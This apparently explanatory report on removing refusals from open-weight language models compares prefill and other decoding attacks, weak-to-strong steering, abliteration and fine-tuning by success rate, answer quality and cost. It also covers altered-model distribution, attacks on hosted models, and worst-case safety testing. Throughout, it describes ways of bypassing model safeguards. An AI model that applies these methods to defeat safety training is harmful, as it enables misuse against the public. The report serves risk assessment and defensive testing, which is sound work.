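| Qwen3-Next Instruct | Over 90% | 97.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 75.4% | 78.2% |

(The best-strategy figures for the first two models follow the paper's main text, which puts them slightly higher than its detailed results do.)

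Struppek and colleagues conclude that the abliterated copies roughly matched an attacker who used all the prefill strategies, but that attacker had 23 times as many tries. With five tries each, abliteration did better on gpt-oss-120b and much better on Qwen3-Next Thinking, where the gap was 46 points. On Qwen3-Next Instruct, both methods succeeded on more than 90% of requests.

### Quality compared

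The team also had GPT-5.2 compare the best response from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it preferred the prefilled response 86.9% of the time. For Qwen3-Next Instruct and Thinking, it preferred the abliterated copy's response 85.8% and 92.2% of the time. When the team used a prefill written specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking, GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled response more often, in 28.5% of comparisons.

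Struppek and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. The best prefilled response probably came from a larger pool of attempts, which would favour prefills and may explain part of the result for gpt-oss-120b. The preference for abliterated Qwen3-Next models is more convincing because it appeared despite this likely advantage for prefills. The judge didn't check whether any of the responses were correct.

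Abliteration can also affect behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models a financial forecasting task. The original models completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. This change in judgement does not necessarily mean a loss of accuracy, since none of the models forecast with any skill.

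Removing a model's refusals may also do little to increase the useful help it gives. Young cites a study in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Neither decoding attacks nor fine-tuning has a general advantage in quality. Decoding attacks don't change the weights, so they avoid the side effects of editing them, but they can reduce quality in other ways. Skipping gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made it much worse at mathematics, while the accuracy of a model that Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned to stop refusing hardly changed.

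### Models too large to fine-tune cheaply

The main argument for weak-to-strong jailbreaking is that it takes fewer computing resources than fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues describe fine-tuning a 70B model as resource-intensive and present steering with small models as a way to avoid it. The memory requirements partly support this. At two bytes per parameter, a 70B model takes up 140 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning must also store gradients and optimiser state, which commonly brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes. Steering with two 7B models adds only 28 gigabytes to the original 140.

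But the team didn't fine-tune a 70B model, so the comparison is missing at the size where the cost argument matters most. Adapter methods such as LoRA are also a cheaper way to alter a large model, because they keep the original weights fixed and train a small number of added ones, which removes most of the extra memory that full fine-tuning needs. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned a 70B Llama model to refuse mathematics, so a research team can train a model of that size. Abliteration doesn't need this kind of training, and FAR.AI's comparison included an abliterated model with about 120 billion parameters.

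Steering also needs a small unsafe model, which someone must fine-tune or find online, since an untuned base model worked much less well. The attack therefore still depends on the fine-tuning it is supposed to avoid, though on a smaller scale.

Prefills have a clearer resource advantage over fine-tuning, since they need no second model and almost no extra memory. They are most likely to be useful soon after a very large model is released, before anyone has published an altered copy. In the survey by 10a Labs, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so altered copies of the largest models are probably scarcer. The advantage of prefills may not last long, since one producer altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

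The cost of running very large models also limits who can attack them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, point out that serving or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect most of the risk from these models to come from well-resourced attackers. These attackers can also most easily pay for fine-tuning, so they have the least need for a cheaper method.

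### No altered file to remove

A prefill works on the official weights, so it involves no altered model that a model-sharing site could delete and no unusual download that anyone could notice.

Deleting altered models seems to achieve little. Kapoor and colleagues note that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. According to 10a Labs, copies on other accounts and sites keep an altered model available after the original disappears. One account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from the main site after the survey. The firm says those copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many.

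Better enforcement could change this, because three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. If sites removed altered models effectively, prefills and altered sampling settings would matter more. Steering would gain less importance because it depends on an altered small model, although small models are the most common in circulation and would be the hardest to remove completely.

### Less skill

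Prefilling a response takes very little code, and some hosted interfaces support it directly. Changing the temperature takes no code. Someone who couldn't fine-tune a model might be able to do either.

The right comparison for this person, however, is with downloading an altered copy. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They stress that the groups interact, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to run without modifying anything.

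Some of these users don't run the model themselves. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend altered models, including 110 that refer to a messaging app, where people can use the model like any other chatbot. The firm classified a quarter of the 1,643 as explicitly malicious, again without checking its classifications against human labels.

A prefill can also take some skill to write. In FAR.AI's tests, generic affirmations worked less than 20% of the time, and an abliterated model wrote the openings for most of the better strategies. An attacker who had that model could ask it directly, so the prefill would help only if the target model gave better answers. People can write such openings by hand, so prefills don't depend on an altered model as steering does. But an opening that takes more thought to write saves the attacker less effort compared with downloading an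 altered model.

### Refusals that survive editing

Decoding attacks and weight edits can also work together. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, adding a generic prefill to abliteration raised the attack success rate by 30 points on an unprotected 3B Llama model. The prefill made almost no difference on the 8B model, where the edit had left fewer refusals to overcome.

The combination could be useful against newer models that keep many refusals after an edit, as some did in Young's tests. Those results depended on the search budget, though, so an attacker might get past the remaining refusals by searching longer for a better edit. The combination could also matter if tamper-resistant training made fine-tuning much more expensive, because a decoding attack needs no training. But tamper-resistant training hasn't reliably done this, and abliteration defeated several of these safeguards more often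 than a generic prefill did.

### Hosted models that accept prefixes

Kapoor and colleagues' framework gives a different result for closed models, where the attacker can't change the weights or download an altered copy. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported that attackers can gain some of the same control over decoding in hosted models that return only text, if users can supply the start of an answer, though this takes many repeated queries.

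Attacks on hosted models are a stronger case for marginal risk because the usual alternatives are missing, but providers also have the most control over them. A provider can limit repeated queries, close an account, or stop accepting prefixes, as Anthropic has done for its recent Claude models. Filters may also catch harmful answers that the model fails to refuse. In tests by Brůna and colleagues, a fixed prefix succeeded on most requests to one hosted model and almost none to another, so allowing prefixes doesn't always lead to harmful answers.

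Kapoor and colleagues point out that some providers of closed-weight models offer fine-tuning as a service, and that customers can use it to weaken a model's safety training. Where a provider offers both prefixes and fine-tuning, an attacker could use either. If a hosted model has open weights, an attacker with enough computing power can avoid the provider's controls by downloading them.

### A cheap lower bound for safety tests

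Decoding attacks are also useful to people who test models. Let H be the most harmful help that anyone could get from a model by any method, and let h_t be the help that a tester gets with method t. Then

H ≥ max_t h_t

Any successful attack therefore sets a minimum for H. Suppose the model that refuses mathematics solves none of 100 problems when asked normally, 70 with a prefill, and 85 after fine-tuning. A developer who reported only the first result would suggest that users can't get the model to solve mathematics problems. The prefill shows within minutes that this is wrong, and fine-tuning raises the minimum from 70 to 85.

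Tse and colleagues write that ordinary input-output tests can give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Strictly, tampering tests also give a lower bound, because another attacker might use better data or more computing power. They give an upper bound only if the tester did at least as well as any real attacker could.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a tampering test of this kind by adversarially fine-tuning the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model web access, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag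 challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased biological capability but didn't substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

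A prefill couldn't have replaced this test. It can bypass a refusal, but it can't teach a model new skills or make it better at using a browser. A prefill can also make answers worse, so a poor result with one doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Fine-tuning results, however, don't show how little effort an ordinary user needs to get past the refusals.

Decoding attacks are easier to repeat than fine-tuning because they cost less. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. Repeating a worst-case fine-tuning study each time would be expensive, but the developer could run a fixed set of prefills on every version. Outside researchers could do the same as soon as the weights were public. If the prefills bypassed nearly every refusal, the developer would have good reason to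 assess the model's capabilities as though it never refused.

### How the stakes change as open models improve

The harm these methods can cause depends on what the model can do. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues wrote that open-weight models were still less capable than the latest closed ones but that the gap might narrow. Later that year, Tse and colleagues described open-weight models' capabilities as increasingly at the frontier.

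If an open model is far behind the best closed models, misusing it may offer little beyond what attackers can already get cheaply elsewhere, and defenders have had time to prepare for its abilities. If it matches them, an attacker can get similar abilities without a provider's filters or monitoring. This makes every way of removing refusals more dangerous, but it doesn't by itself make decoding attacks more useful than fine-tuning or using an altered copy of the model.

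Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open model that outperforms the best closed models, standard evaluations for one that matches them, and lighter checks for one well below them. They also describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then more broadly through an interface, and finally as open weights. This gives testers time to try both decoding attacks and fine-tuning while the developer can still withhold the weights.

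Comparing each model only with existing ones can hide a gradual increase in risk. If five successive releases each increased a dangerous capability by 5%, every step might look acceptable, but the total increase would be about 28%. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as the difference each release makes.
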